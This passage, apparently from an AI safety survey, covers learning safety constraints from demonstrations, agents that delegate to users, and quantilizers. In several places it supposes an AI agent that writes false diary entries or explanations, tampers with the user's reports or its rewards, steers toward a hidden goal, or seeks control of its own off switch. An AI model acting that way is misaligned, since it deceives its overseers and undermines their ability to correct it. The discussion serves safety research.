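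In a second experiment, 16 volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry had already estimated how people walk when the room is empty. Their method used the new walks to detect an obstacle in the middle of the room. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares, but these made visits to the others unlikely. It also marked three squares where there was no obstacle.

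The method needs a complete description of how actions change the world, and it works only when the world is divided into separate squares or similar units. Anwar and colleagues removed both requirements by training a neural network to give each action in each situation a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). An agent first learns to earn as much reward as it can under the current scores. Training then raises the network's scores for the expert's steps and lowers them for the agent's, and the two stages repeat. A further term in the training favours as few constraints as possible. Anwar and colleagues report that the learned constraints also work for agents with different bodies or rewards. This is an advantage over copying the expert, whose exact movements may be no use to a robot with another body.

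### Learning from demonstrations of mixed safety

Scobee and Sastry's method requires every demonstration to obey the constraint. If the person on the tiled floor steps on the bottom middle tile once in a thousand walks, the formula assigns zero probability to any constraint against that tile. This is a serious limitation for learning from ordinary users, who sometimes roll through stop signs.

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) learns only from recordings, with no trial runs and no numerical rewards or costs. It receives a large collection of successful runs of varying safety and a small collection labelled unsafe, such as recordings of drivers running red lights.

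The program first trains a model that gives each step a cost between 0 and 1. If the steps of an unsafe run add up to *C*₁ and those of a run from the large collection add up to *C*₂, with later steps counting slightly less, the model's probability that the first run is the worse one is

e^(*C*₁) / (e^(*C*₁) + e^(*C*₂)).

Training pushes this probability towards 1. Some runs in the large collection are as unsafe as the selected ones, so the comparison is sometimes wrong, but the selected runs are less safe on average. The program then imitates the large collection while avoiding actions that it predicts will lead to high costs.

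Burnwal and colleagues tested the program on six simulated tasks. In three of them, a robot had to move as fast as possible within a speed limit. In the other three, it had to move around without colliding with anything or entering hazardous areas. They compared the program with behavioural cloning on the large collection and with three methods that also use the unsafe runs. They report that, averaged over the tasks, it outperformed the best of these by nearly 2.8 times while still earning high rewards. It was about as safe as a program trained with the true rewards and costs. When they reduced the number of unsafe runs on one task from 50 to 5, performance gradually fell, since fewer runs cover fewer kinds of unsafe behaviour.

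### Judging situations outside the demonstrations

An agent will also encounter situations that no user demonstrated. It could avoid them all and accomplish little, or enter any that promise a high reward and risk disaster. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) proposes a program called SafeQIL as a compromise.

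SafeQIL trains a classifier to estimate the probability *p* that a situation comes from the demonstrations. It multiplies the task reward by *p* and adds a penalty of (1 − *p*) log *p*, which lowers the reward by about 0.01 points at *p* = 0.9 and about 2.1 at *p* = 0.1. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar situation more highly than a step in a similar demonstrated one. An agent that has left the demonstrated situations therefore has an incentive to return to them.

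Papadopoulos and Vouros collected 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks and trained every method three times. The table shows the average safety cost of a run, with the reward in brackets. ICRL is Anwar and colleagues' method, in the safer of the two settings tested. VICRL is a later version that tracks uncertainty about the constraints. The imitation method rewards behaviour that a classifier cannot distinguish from the demonstrations, and the last method learns from reward alone.

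| | Reach a goal among obstacles | Stay within a boundary | Press buttons | Push an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrator | 0 (11.4) | 0 (24.3) | 0 (14.1) | 0 (7.5) |
| SafeQIL | 34.2 (5.3) | 29.3 (27.1) | 70.1 (−3.8) | 57.2 (−0.6) |
| ICRL | 42.8 (−0.5) | 34.1 (8.2) | 145.9 (−15.8) | 178.8 (1.2) |
| VICRL | 63.0 (21.9) | 5.5 (26.3) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 55.8 (−9.1) |
| Imitation | 44.8 (7.2) | 34.0 (11.9) | 98.2 (0.1) | 88.0 (0.8) |
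| Reward alone | 49.2 (27.5) | 392.2 (58.8) | 299.3 (19.5) | 245.4 (1.5) |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30–92% compared with learning from reward alone. VICRL had a lower cost on three of the four tasks, though on two of those it earned much less reward. Many of the differences are uncertain. SafeQIL's cost on the button task, for instance, was 70 with a standard deviation of 73.

The comparison with the human demonstrators matters more for safety. They had no safety costs, and on three of the tasks they earned more than SafeQIL. All four programs trained on these perfectly safe demonstrations still broke the rules. The figures are average costs, so they do not show what share of runs contained a violation, but even one violation would be too many if it led into a trap. SafeQIL also learns partly from trial runs, which are too risky in accounts work.

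### When part of the behaviour is missing

In all these experiments, the learner sees the behaviour that kept the demonstrator safe. If some of that behaviour is missing, constraint inference can fail in two opposite ways. The argument for this applies Scobee and Sastry's formula to the invented clerk and is not one of their results.

A learner can mistake an action the user always performs offline for a forbidden one. Suppose the clerk's software has a "call supplier" button that the agent could use, but she prefers her desk phone and never clicks it. Because its reward includes the cost of fraud, the learner predicts that she will click the button at least occasionally. If it predicts a click on just 1% of invoices, the probability of no clicks in 1,000 invoices is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004. A constraint against using the button makes this record about 23,000 times more probable, so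 the learner adds the constraint.

This happens only if the learner predicts the act. If its reward gave her no reason to call, the missing clicks would be unsurprising under its model, just as the missing diagonal moves were under Scobee and Sastry's. Skalse and Abate mention a related result by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, who found that a learner's mistakes about which options a person was choosing between are catastrophic in some cases.

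A danger can look harmless to the learner if the user always averts it through actions that are not recorded. The clerk paid 960 invoices with new bank details, but the record omits her calls. All 960 payments would therefore seem to violate a constraint against paying such invoices without a call, and the formula gives that constraint a probability of zero. The same problem would arise in Anwar and colleagues' example if the expert phoned a keeper, who caged the lion before the expert crossed the lower bridge. If the record contained only the expert's walks, the learner would have no reason to forbid the bridge, and the agent would meet the lion.

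In the clerk's case, the agent makes both errors. It learns that it may pay into new accounts and that it must not call suppliers, even though the payments are dangerous without those calls.

If the reward favours speed, the clerk would gain by paying invoices with new bank details quickly, but she always pauses over them for four minutes. The learner could infer a rule against paying these invoices in under four minutes. An agent following that rule would still pay the fraudster after waiting four minutes.

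Making the learner stricter or more lenient doesn't solve the problem. Anwar and colleagues' preference for few constraints makes the agent less likely to forbid calls but more likely to overlook a real danger. SafeQIL's caution about unfamiliar situations has the opposite effect. It would discourage the agent from opening a call window that never appeared in the demonstrations, while payments to new accounts would look familiar.

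Examples of unsafe behaviour help only if they look different from safe behaviour in the record. Suppose the firm gives Burnwal and colleagues' program the records of a careless clerk who never called and paid several fraudsters. On screen, her payments look exactly like the careful clerk's. The program might learn that paying is riskier than rejecting, and reject more invoices of every kind, but it could not learn which payments were safe.

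A designer who knew about the desk phone could correct the first error by removing "never call suppliers" from the list of possible constraints. The agent would then be free to call, but it would still have no reason to, because the record would show 960 payments that seemed safe without a call.

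## Letting the agent ask the user

An agent can delegate some decisions to the user and learn from what she does, instead of settling every case from the record. The clerk's agent would be safe on every invoice it handed back, because she would phone the supplier before clicking. But always asking would save her no work, so the agent needs a rule for when to ask, and that rule can use only what the agent sees.

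### What the user has to get right

Kosoy's essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a scheme that demands a lot of the user. The agent doesn't know how the world works or what counts as a good result, and only the user can see the rewards. Her actions are the agent's only evidence about her goals, so her most likely action has to be the best one.

A Boltzmann-rational user, who sometimes makes mistakes, qualifies if her consistency, β, is high enough. Here the value of each action is expressed as a share of the total achievable value. If one action's share is larger than another's by Δ, she is *e*^(βΔ) times as likely to choose it.

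Let *t* be the number of steps over which the agent plans, *V*(*t*) its expected score on a scale from 0 to 1, and *V**(*t*) the best score that any policy could expect. The guarantee is that

*V**(*t*) − *V*(*t*) → 0 as *t* → ∞.

This holds for every environment on the agent's list of hypotheses, including environments with traps.

One of the essay's readers explained how the agent decides when to delegate. It estimates how much of the total value it might lose by choosing an action itself, and delegates to the user if that loss would exceed 1/(β*t*^(1/3)). Over *t* steps, it therefore loses at most about *t*^(2/3)/β through its own choices. It delegates on at most about *t*^(2/3) steps and loses about 1/β each time, because the user sometimes picks a worse action, so it also loses at most about *t*^(2/3)/β by delegating. Both losses vanish in the long run only if β grows faster than *t*^(2/3),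 which is 100 for a plan of 1,000 steps and 10,000 for a plan of a million.

This condition is less demanding than it sounds when each reward depends only on the latest action and observation. One step's reward is then 1/*t* of the total, so a user who weighs immediate rewards with fixed consistency has a β that grows in proportion to *t*. The condition is harder to meet when an action's harm appears much later. Such a user also in effect knows the true environment, which is unrealistic, as the essay acknowledges. If she only has beliefs about it, the agent approaches the best performance possible given those beliefs, so it cannot learn from her to avoid a danger she has never heard of.

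The user can be much less reliable if the agent sees the rewards directly. In a follow-up essay, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017), Kosoy requires only that the user avoid catastrophes and sometimes take a nearly optimal action. In later work, Kosoy assumes that in every state the user takes the best long-term action with a probability above some fixed ε.

If there are no traps, even a user who acts at random can meet both conditions. The agent would do badly if it always delegated to her, so it has to use the rewards to learn which of her possible actions is best.

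The agent starts with *N* hypotheses, each a joint guess about how the world works and how the user behaves. It picks one at random, favouring the more probable ones, and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis gives the user zero probability of taking that action. If one does, the agent delegates to the user. After each action, it updates the probabilities and drops any hypothesis that falls below a cut-off η. After a fixed number of steps, it picks a hypothesis again.

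The check works because the user never enters a trap. As long as the agent has not ruled out the true hypothesis, any action that passes the check is one the real user might take, so it cannot lead into a trap. In Kosoy's pair of environments, where either *a* or *b* ends all future reward, the agent needs to ask only once. The user would never take *a* in one environment or *b* in the other, so neither action passes the check and the agent delegates the first step. If the user takes *a*, the agent rules out the environment in which *a* is the trap and takes *a* itself from then on.

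Kosoy's guarantee limits the agent's *regret*, the amount by which its expected score (again from 0 to 1) falls short of the best possible. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward *n* steps ahead counts γ^*n* times as much as one now. The agent then plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. When γ is close enough to 1,

regret < *C* [*N*⁶ ln *N* (1/ε + *A*)(τ + 1)(1 − γ)]^(1/4).

*C* is a constant, *A* is the number of actions, and τ measures how bad recoverable mistakes can be. Planning 16 times further ahead halves this limit and only about doubles the number of delegations. But going from 10 hypotheses to 100 makes the limit about 38 times larger, and an agent in an office would need far more than 100. The agent could also drop the true hypothesis, with a probability of at most η(*N* − 1), which is 0.9% for 10 hypotheses and a cut-off of 0.1%.

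Kosoy conceded in the 2017 essay that her requirements were "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". The user must already be able to avoid any catastrophe, so the requirements do not suit an agent meant to prevent catastrophes that the user cannot. *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions a variant that can prevent such catastrophes. It also reports that, under certain assumptions, delegation prevents anyone from tampering with the agent's rewards or the advice it receives.

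### Asking when models of the user disagree

Kosoy's agent tries to outperform the user, while Cohen and colleagues' imitator only tries to act as she would and needs no rewards.

1. It starts with a list of models of the user, each with a weight, which is the probability that the model is the true one.
2. Whenever the user acts, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to her action. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
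3. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
4. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
5. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the user to act.

If *u*ₖ is the *k*th kept model and *h* is the history so far, the last two steps are

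π(*a* | *h*) = minₖ *u*ₖ(*a* | *h*),

P(ask | *h*) = 1 − Σ π(*a* | *h*), summing over all actions.

The second step counts only actions that the user chose, so the imitator avoids the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe.

Suppose a clerk sometimes receives an invoice that is £5 too high, and the agent has two equally probable models of what she does.

| | Pay | Reject | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
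| Model A | 90% | 10% | |
| Model B | 60% | 40% | |
| Agent | 60% | 10% | 30% |

If A is true, the agent never pays or rejects on its own more often than she would. Including the cases it hands back to her, the overall rejection rate is 13% (10% + 0.3 × 10%), slightly more than her 10%. Such differences can build up over a long task, so the agent's history will resemble hers only if it eventually asks rarely.

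The agent learns from whether the user pays when it asks. With α at 0.1, six payments in a row are enough to reduce B's weight below 10%, and the agent then relies on A alone and stops asking. If B is true, there is a 4.7% chance (0.6^6) that the user pays the first six times and misleads the agent. With α at 0.001, the agent needs 18 payments in a row before it stops asking, and the chance that the user pays the first 18 times if B is true is about 1 in 10,000.

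In general, if the true model has a starting weight *w*, the chance that the agent ever stops considering it is at most α/*w*. Cohen and colleagues also prove a limit on the expected total of the cubed probabilities of asking:

E[Σ P(ask)³] ≤ *A*(24/*w* + 12)/α³.

This total is finite even over an endless task, so the agent asks less and less often over time, although it may never stop entirely. A smaller α protects better against dropping the true model, but making α ten times smaller raises the limit a thousandfold.

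They tested the imitator on their travel agent's restaurant requests. The imitator had about half a million models of the travel agent's choices for three clients, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. A client quit if the recommendations made some other set of preferences more than 100 times as likely as the client's real one. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the travel agent about 487 times on average, and no client quit. A client needed a recommendation on three steps in eight, so the imitator asked her for roughly 4% of the recommendations.

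The simulation is more encouraging than the theorem. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the cubes of 32,768 probabilities can never add up to more than 32,768. Cohen and colleagues call the limit's dependence on α "unfortunate" and do not know whether a better limit exists. Their proofs require a model on the list to match the real user exactly, and they acknowledge that in many settings none will.

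### Traps the user almost never enters

In an online discussion of the two approaches, Cohen asked Kosoy about a trap that the user enters with a probability of one in a billion. Kosoy's agent delegates only if some hypothesis gives the user zero probability of taking an action. The action that leads to the trap can therefore pass this check, and the agent may take it every time if its plan recommends it. Cohen asked whether this meant there was no limit on the agent's chance of entering the trap.

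Kosoy agreed that it did, because her paper assumes the user has exactly zero probability of taking an unsafe action. She thought she could easily extend the result to a user who takes unsafe actions with some small probability δ, far below ε, but the designer would have to know both δ and ε to get the best guarantee. Cohen wanted a limit on how much more likely the agent is than the user to take an unsafe action, without the designer having to know how likely the user is to enter each trap. His imitator needs only a guess at *w*. Kosoy attributed the difference to their aims, since an agent that must do better than the user needs stronger assumptions than one that copies the user.

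Kosoy's earlier scheme allows for occasional unsafe actions, but its protection is also uneven. By her rough figures, the user takes an unsafe action with probability at most *e*^(−β) on each step, while the agent's chance of taking one over the whole period is at most *t*^(2/3)/β. If *t* and β are both a million, the user will practically never take an unsafe action, but the upper limit on the agent's chance of taking one is 1%.

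Cohen's rule handles a single step better. While the true model is among those the agent keeps, the agent will choose the one-in-a-billion action on its own with probability at most one in a billion. The proven limit for whole histories is much weaker. As the user's probability *p* of causing a bad event falls, the limit falls only about as fast as 1/(ln(1/*p*))³. With the figures from the restaurant example, it drops below 100% only when ln(1/*p*) exceeds about 6 × 10¹⁹, and a *p* of one in a billion gives about 21. If the user would never cause an event, however, the limit for that event is zero as long as the true model is never dropped.

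### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Kosoy's result requires a finite number of situations, so an agent with enough time can ask about all of them. But real situations rarely repeat exactly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) allows for infinitely many situations, irreversible mistakes, and an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment.

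Their agent contains a learning program that proposes an action at each step. If the user took that action in a sufficiently similar situation when the agent asked before, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it asks her and does what she does. It also occasionally asks at random, which trains the learning program.

This works only if what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let *m*(*s*, *a*) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *u*(*s*) the action that the user would take there. The assumption, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation, is that

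|*m*(*s*, *u*(*s*)) − *m*(*s*, *u*(*s*′))| ≤ *L* × distance(*s*, *s*′).

In their example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries a similar cancer risk to a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumps above 3 mm, the agent needs a description of the spots that places these two sizes far apart.

The guarantee compares the agent with the user, who may be far from optimal. Over *T* steps, both the shortfall in the agent's total reward and the number of questions grow at most in proportion to

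*T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)),

apart from constants and logarithms, where *n* is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Per step, both therefore shrink towards zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for infinitely many situations with irreversible mistakes and no resets. The agent's added risk of catastrophe over the whole task also shrinks as *T* grows, because for a longer task it sets a stricter standard for what counts as similar.

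The guarantee weakens quickly as descriptions become more detailed. With one measurement and a million steps, the formula allows the agent to ask on about 3% of steps, ignoring the constants. With ten measurements, it allows about 53%, and halving that share would require a task about 4 million times longer. Plaut and colleagues describe the limits as "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large, and think starting with a set of recorded examples could improve them. They don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. Besides local generalisation, they assume that the agent measures similarity perfectly, observes everything relevant about the situation, and knows a suitably limited class of policies that includes the user's.

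### Taking over in the middle of a plan

All these schemes rely on the user acting well whenever the agent hands her control. A critic of Kosoy's approach questioned this, arguing that the user might need to understand much of the agent's reasoning, including its picture of the world, to choose safely in the middle of a plan. Someone who prepared a database change herself knows which steps remain and why their order matters, but if an agent did the first half, she may see only half-finished commands.

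Kosoy accepted that this was a real problem. She suggested that the user keep a diary of as much of her reasoning as possible while she works. The diary would count as part of the environment, so an agent that learned to act as the user does would have to keep it too. When the user took over, she could read why the agent had acted as it did. The designer might also build in the assumption that writing in the diary has no effect on the rest of the world.

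The critic replied that this solved only part of the problem, because the agent's actions may already have put the user in a situation she does not understand. If the agent is building a nuclear reactor, she may not know which next step is safe. The agent could write the plan in the diary first, but then the proposal amounts to requiring the agent to explain itself. Kosoy did not dispute that, but thought the advantage was that designers would not need a separate technique to get the explanation. The user wouldn't build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of how reactors work, so an agent limited to what she would do wouldn't either.

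That answer depends on whether the agent's entries are true and whether she can judge them. An agent that has learned what her entries look like may be able to write a convincing one that misstates its reasons. She may also fail to spot an error in an explanation of a reactor. The diary is most useful where she could have done the work herself, as with the half-finished database change.

### What the user was about to do

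When the agent delegates, the user acts in its place. The user can also help by only showing the agent what she intends to do and leaving the final choice to the agent.

In *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) simulate a physician who treats a patient over many visits. She sees the patient's corticosteroid level, mood and wealth, and decides whether to give a drug. For privacy reasons, the agent sees only the corticosteroid level. It has a complete model of how treatment affects the patient, but acting alone it does no better than choosing treatments at random. The physician does worse than random. An agent that sees the treatment she is about to give, and may then choose a different one, outperforms all the others.

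A simpler invented case shows how a bad decision can help an agent. Suppose a hidden factor makes the drug right for half the patients and wrong for the rest, and the physician sees the factor but always misreads it, so she is wrong every time. An agent that cannot see the factor is right half the time on its own, but if it sees what she intends to do, it can do the opposite and be right every time.

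In symbols, the agent compares the expected results of different actions *x* given the situation *s* and her intended action *x*′:

E[*Y*ₓ | *s*, *x*′].

*Y*ₓ is the result that would follow if the agent took action *x*. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the best policy that takes the user's intentions into account is never worse than the best policy that doesn't. They also prove that the agent loses nothing by ignoring her if her decisions depend only on things the agent can see. Otherwise, her advice may remain valuable no matter how much the agent has learned. Zhang and Bareinboim also work out how an agent should plan when it can consult her only a limited number of times.

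### Whether the agent would ask about the invoices

None of these papers covers an unrecorded phone call. Applied to the invented clerk, their rules allow an agent to stop asking even though it has no way to recognise a fraud.

Suppose Cohen's imitator has three models of the clerk, in which she pays 95%, 96% and 97% of invoices with new bank details. The imitator pays with probability 95%, rejects with probability 3% and asks her with probability 2%. It asks about roughly 20 of 1,000 invoices, of which fewer than one, on average, is fraudulent. With more data, all the plausible models put the figure at 96%, and the imitator stops asking. It then pays about 38 of the 40 fraudulent invoices, as it would under the matching rule.

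The agent is right about the clerk's clicks. On screen, she does pay 96% of the time, so one of the models can be true, and the theorems about asking less and copying her better still apply. But the limit on bad events also requires fairness, which is Cohen and colleagues' name for the third premise of the argument for safety, and the clerk's calls make that premise false. They write that without fairness, "it's unclear what imitation accomplishes".

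Kosoy's agent would not ask either. Every plausible hypothesis gives the clerk some chance of paying and some chance of rejecting, so both actions pass the check. The problem is worse because the agent assumes that she never enters a trap, and so takes her payments as proof that paying is safe. In Kosoy's model, the user also bases her choices on a state that the agent sees, so no hypothesis can describe a clerk who acts on what she heard on the phone.

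The agent that Plaut and colleagues designed cannot distinguish a fraudulent invoice from genuine ones that the clerk has paid. The distance between them is zero, so the agent treats the situation as familiar. This case breaks the assumption that the agent observes everything relevant. It also breaks the assumption that the user always does the same thing in the same situation, and developers could notice this second violation. If the clerk pays one invoice and rejects another that looks identical, she may be using information that the record lacks.

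The firm could make the agent ask whenever her response to identical screens varies. This would protect the firm here, but the same rule would make an agent ask about every restaurant for clients who like variety. And if fraud is rare, her recorded responses may never vary, just as a record of driving may contain no emergencies.

Asking at random helps only in proportion to how often the agent asks. If it hands back a random half of the invoices, it hands back about half the frauds and can still pay the other 20. In the papers by Kosoy, Cohen and Plaut, the agent can ask less over time because it learns from the answers. Here, answers about one supplier don't help the agent judge the next, so it would have to keep asking about every invoice.

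If the firm knows that the clerk calls the supplier, Zhang and Bareinboim's result supports the right conclusion, which is that the agent can't assume it can do without her. Her intention depends on the supplier's answer, which the agent can't see. But she has to make the call before she states her intention. If the agent asks what she would do and she answers from the screen alone, her answer adds no information to what the agent already has.

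The clerk could record her calls in a diary. Each of her payments would then follow an entry such as "phoned the supplier, account confirmed", so Kosoy's agent would delegate any payment without one. However, the agent might write the entry itself. The clerk writes those words for 96% of the invoices, so writing them would pass the check, and so would paying afterwards. The diary protects the firm only if the agent cannot record a call that nobody made, for example because the phone system creates the entries.

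The firm could also tell the agent to hand every invoice with new bank details back to the clerk. She would still phone all 1,000 suppliers, and the agent would save her time only on invoices whose bank details had not changed.

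## Improving on the user while staying close to the user's behaviour

An agent that copies its user, or hands her the difficult cases, performs about as well as she does. It may be faster or cheaper, but people most want help with tasks they find hard, and if the user usually fails at a task, an agent that copies her accurately will usually fail at it too.

An obvious way to improve on the user is to have the agent maximise a score, but scores leave things out. MIRI gives the example of an agent that is tasked with winning money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Several proposals therefore combine copying with maximising. The agent pursues a score, but only through behaviour that a trusted *base policy*, usually a model of the user's own policy, might have produced.

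### Choosing among the user's better options

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* of the actions the base policy might take.

1. Rank the possible actions by score.
2. Keep actions from the top of the ranking until they account for a fraction *q* of the base policy's probability. If the last action would exceed *q*, keep only part of its probability.
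3. Choose at random among the kept actions, in proportion to the probability kept for each.

With *q* at 100%, the agent simply imitates. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser.

Let *u*(*a*) be the probability that the base policy takes action *a*, and *P*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer does. The third step multiplies the probabilities of the kept actions by 1/*q*, and the quantilizer never takes the others, so

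*P*(*a*) ≤ *u*(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be the expected harm from action *a*, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all the actions gives

Σ *P*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *u*(*a*) *c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base policy. In MIRI's examples, a 10% quantilizer causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as the base policy, and a 1% quantilizer at most 100 times as much. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, because this bound holds for every possible *c*.

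No other agent can score higher than a quantilizer while offering the same protection. Suppose that only one action does any harm. To respect the limit, an agent may take that action at most 1/*q* times as often as the base policy does. The designer doesn't know which action is harmful, so the same cap must apply to every action. An agent then scores highest by taking the highest-scoring actions as often as the cap allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

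In an invented example, an employee answers complaints, and customers rate her replies out of 10. Once in 1,000 replies, she promises compensation that the firm cannot pay. Customers rate these replies highly, but each one costs the firm £5,000 in the resulting dispute.

| Reply | Share of her replies | Rating | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises compensation | 0.1% | 10 | £5,000 |
| Offers a voucher | 9.9% | 8 | £0 |
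| Apologises and explains | 60% | 6 | £0 |
| Sends the standard letter | 30% | 4 | £0 |

A 10% quantilizer keeps the first two kinds of reply. It promises compensation 1% of the time and offers a voucher the other 99%. The next table compares it with quantilizers that use other values of *q*.

| | Average rating | Average harm per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Employee (*q* = 100%) | 5.6 | £5 |
| *q* = 50% | 6.4 | £10 |
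| *q* = 10% | 8.0 | £50 |
| *q* = 1% | 8.2 | £500 |
| Maximiser | 10 | £5,000 |

Lowering *q* from 100% to 10% gains 2.4 points for an extra £45 per reply, while lowering it from 10% to 1% gains only another 0.2 points for an extra £450. In other tasks the best *q* may be much smaller, and if no action could do much harm, there would be little reason not to maximise.

The protection depends on how safe the base policy is. If a driver rolls through a stop sign 90% of the time and the score rewards short journeys, a 10% quantilizer rolls through every time. This is within its limit of doing anything at most 10 times as often as the driver does.

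In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt and colleagues describe a related design that protects against false rewards. A few states in the agent's world display a higher reward than their true one. A maximiser would head for the highest displayed reward, which may well be false. Their agent instead visits every state, then settles at random in one of those that display a reward of at least δ. With *k* false states among *n*, they set δ at 1 − √(*k*/*n*). Suppose 10 of 1,000 states are false, so that δ is 0.9, and 100 states display at least 0.9. At most 10 of these are false, so the agent settles in a genuine one at least 90% of the time and earns at least 0.81 on average. But an agent that visits every state will enter every trap it can reach, so this version suits only worlds without traps.

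### Many decisions in a row

The limit of 1/*q* applies to one choice. If an agent quantilizes each of a series of choices separately, the limits can multiply. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share each minute, and its base policy is to toss a coin. A 50% quantilizer may sell every time, since that only doubles the base policy's probability of selling. But the base policy sells 20 times in a row in only about one in a million attempts, and the quantilizer may do so on every attempt. If such a run sets off other traders' automatic selling, the expected harm could be about a million times the base policy's.

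One remedy is to quantilize whole plans, so that the agent picks from the best fraction of complete 20-minute sequences. A 50% quantilizer is then at most twice as likely as the coin to produce 20 sales in a row. But the number of possible plans grows quickly with their length. The other remedy is to assume that the harm of a series of choices is the sum of the harms of each choice, in which case the original limit holds for the total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to many-step problems by generalising an assumption of this kind. Its method finds the policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. The assumption fails for the user who keeps one copy of each document on her laptop and another on a server, because deleting a copy does harm only if the other is deleted too.

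### Working from the user's forecasts

A quantilizer needs a score, and for an open-ended project nobody may know how to write one. Kosoy proposed using the user's own forecasts. Her aim was to satisfy what she calls the *Hippocratic principle*, which requires that an AI should not make things worse, by the user's own lights, than leaving the user to carry on alone. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is

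E[(*V*(user) − *V*(agent))₊] ≤ ε.

*V* is how good the outcome is from the user's point of view, and the average runs over the worlds that the agent considers possible. The subscript + replaces negative numbers with zero, so the agent can't make up for doing worse than the user in one possible world by doing better in another. The condition must hold whenever anyone chooses to stop and measure.

An agent could stay close to the user's behaviour simply by always delegating to her. Kosoy's *Hippocratic timeline-driven learning*, which Steven Byrnes explains in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, tries to do better. The user and the agent share a keyboard, and the user keeps reporting how likely she is to succeed or fail if she continues without help. For the next hour, she might give a 0.01% chance of succeeding, a 0.01% chance of failing and a 99.98% chance of still being at work.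 By watching her, the agent learns what she tends to do and how her forecasts change afterwards.

If the agent simply did whatever would make the user most optimistic, it might trick her or tamper with her reports. Kosoy counts any such corruption as failure, and the agent limits the risk by quantilizing. It draws a few samples of what the user might do in the next hour and carries out the one it predicts will leave her with the best forecast.

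Byrnes illustrates the risk with a user who sometimes plays Russian roulette. If the agent hands her control and she plays and survives, it must not conclude that roulette is safe and keep signing her up. Suppose her chance of falling into any trap in the next hour is 1%. An agent that maximised her later optimism might choose roulette every time. An agent that draws five samples of her behaviour can choose a trap only if one appears among the five, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. In general, drawing *n* samples makes any outcome at most *n* times as likely as it would be if the user acted, so *n* corresponds to 1/*q*.

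The agent therefore has to check that the benefit is worth the added risk. Suppose the user has a 30% chance of eventually succeeding on her own. If the agent acts for an hour, it has a 5% chance of falling into a trap. Otherwise, it expects to leave her with a 35% chance of success. Her overall chance is then at least 0.95 × 35%, or about 33%, so the agent should act. If it could raise her chance only to 31%, her overall chance might be as low as 29.5%, so it should delegate.

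The agent can repeat the calculation after each hour, but the benefit must outweigh the risk each time. Over twenty hours, a 5% risk per hour gives a 64% chance of a trap, compared with 18% for the user alone at 1% per hour. The scheme is much more attractive when the user is very unlikely to fail in the next hour, even if she expects to fail eventually.

Kosoy thinks this is typical of hard tasks, so the agent works in short stretches. Suppose that over a whole project, the user would succeed in 1 case out of 1,000 and be misled into reporting success in another 10. An agent that picked among the reported successes would pick a false one 10 times out of 11. But if her chance of being misled within the next hour is one in 10,000, choosing among five samples raises it to at most one in 2,000. Any improvement in her forecast at the end of the hour is then probably genuine.

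In an online discussion of the proposal, one reader worried that repeated quantilizing would let a clever agent steer towards a distant goal of its own through small steps that each looked human. Kosoy answered that the agent in this design has no distant goal, and that in each stretch it aims only at the user's forecast at the end of that stretch. She compared it to a chess program that keeps reaching positions the user judges to be good but would have needed luck to reach herself. The program would play much better than the user, though not as well as one that simply tried to win. The reader pointed out that chess programs now look so much further ahead than people that many of the moves both rate highly may be ones that people misjudge.

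### What the scheme takes for granted

The scheme requires the user to judge her near-term risks accurately. If she reports a 1% chance of a trap when the real chance is 10%, five samples can raise the real chance to 41%, but the agent will still use 5% in its calculations.

Byrnes's objections concern the agent's predictions. He accepts that if the agent predicts accurately enough what the user will do and how she will later judge it, its ordinary outputs will be safe. But he suspects that meeting this condition is the hard part of the problem, and that the proposal obscures this. Suppose the user is about to type a new idea about AI safety. To predict better than she can how the idea will turn out, the agent must already have thought of it and worked through its consequences. Byrnes believes that a program can become that inventive only by trial and error among its own thoughts, with rewards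 for the useful ones. That program would have a goal, such as understanding its subject better, and might find that controlling its own off switch would help it reach that goal.

He therefore expects that anyone who tries to prove a guarantee for a sufficiently capable program will have to deal with that danger directly. He also doubts that future programs will resemble the ones in Kosoy's theory, which update the probabilities of a list of hypotheses. Kosoy replied that she makes no strong claim about how future programs will work and claims only that such guarantees are a useful standard for judging them. This answers his second point better than his first, because a standard can be right even if nobody knows how to build a capable program that meets it.

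Kosoy's later overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), describes a different protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, which is meant to learn the user's values and act on them. She calls the protocol hypothetical and says most of the work on her wider research programme remains to be done.

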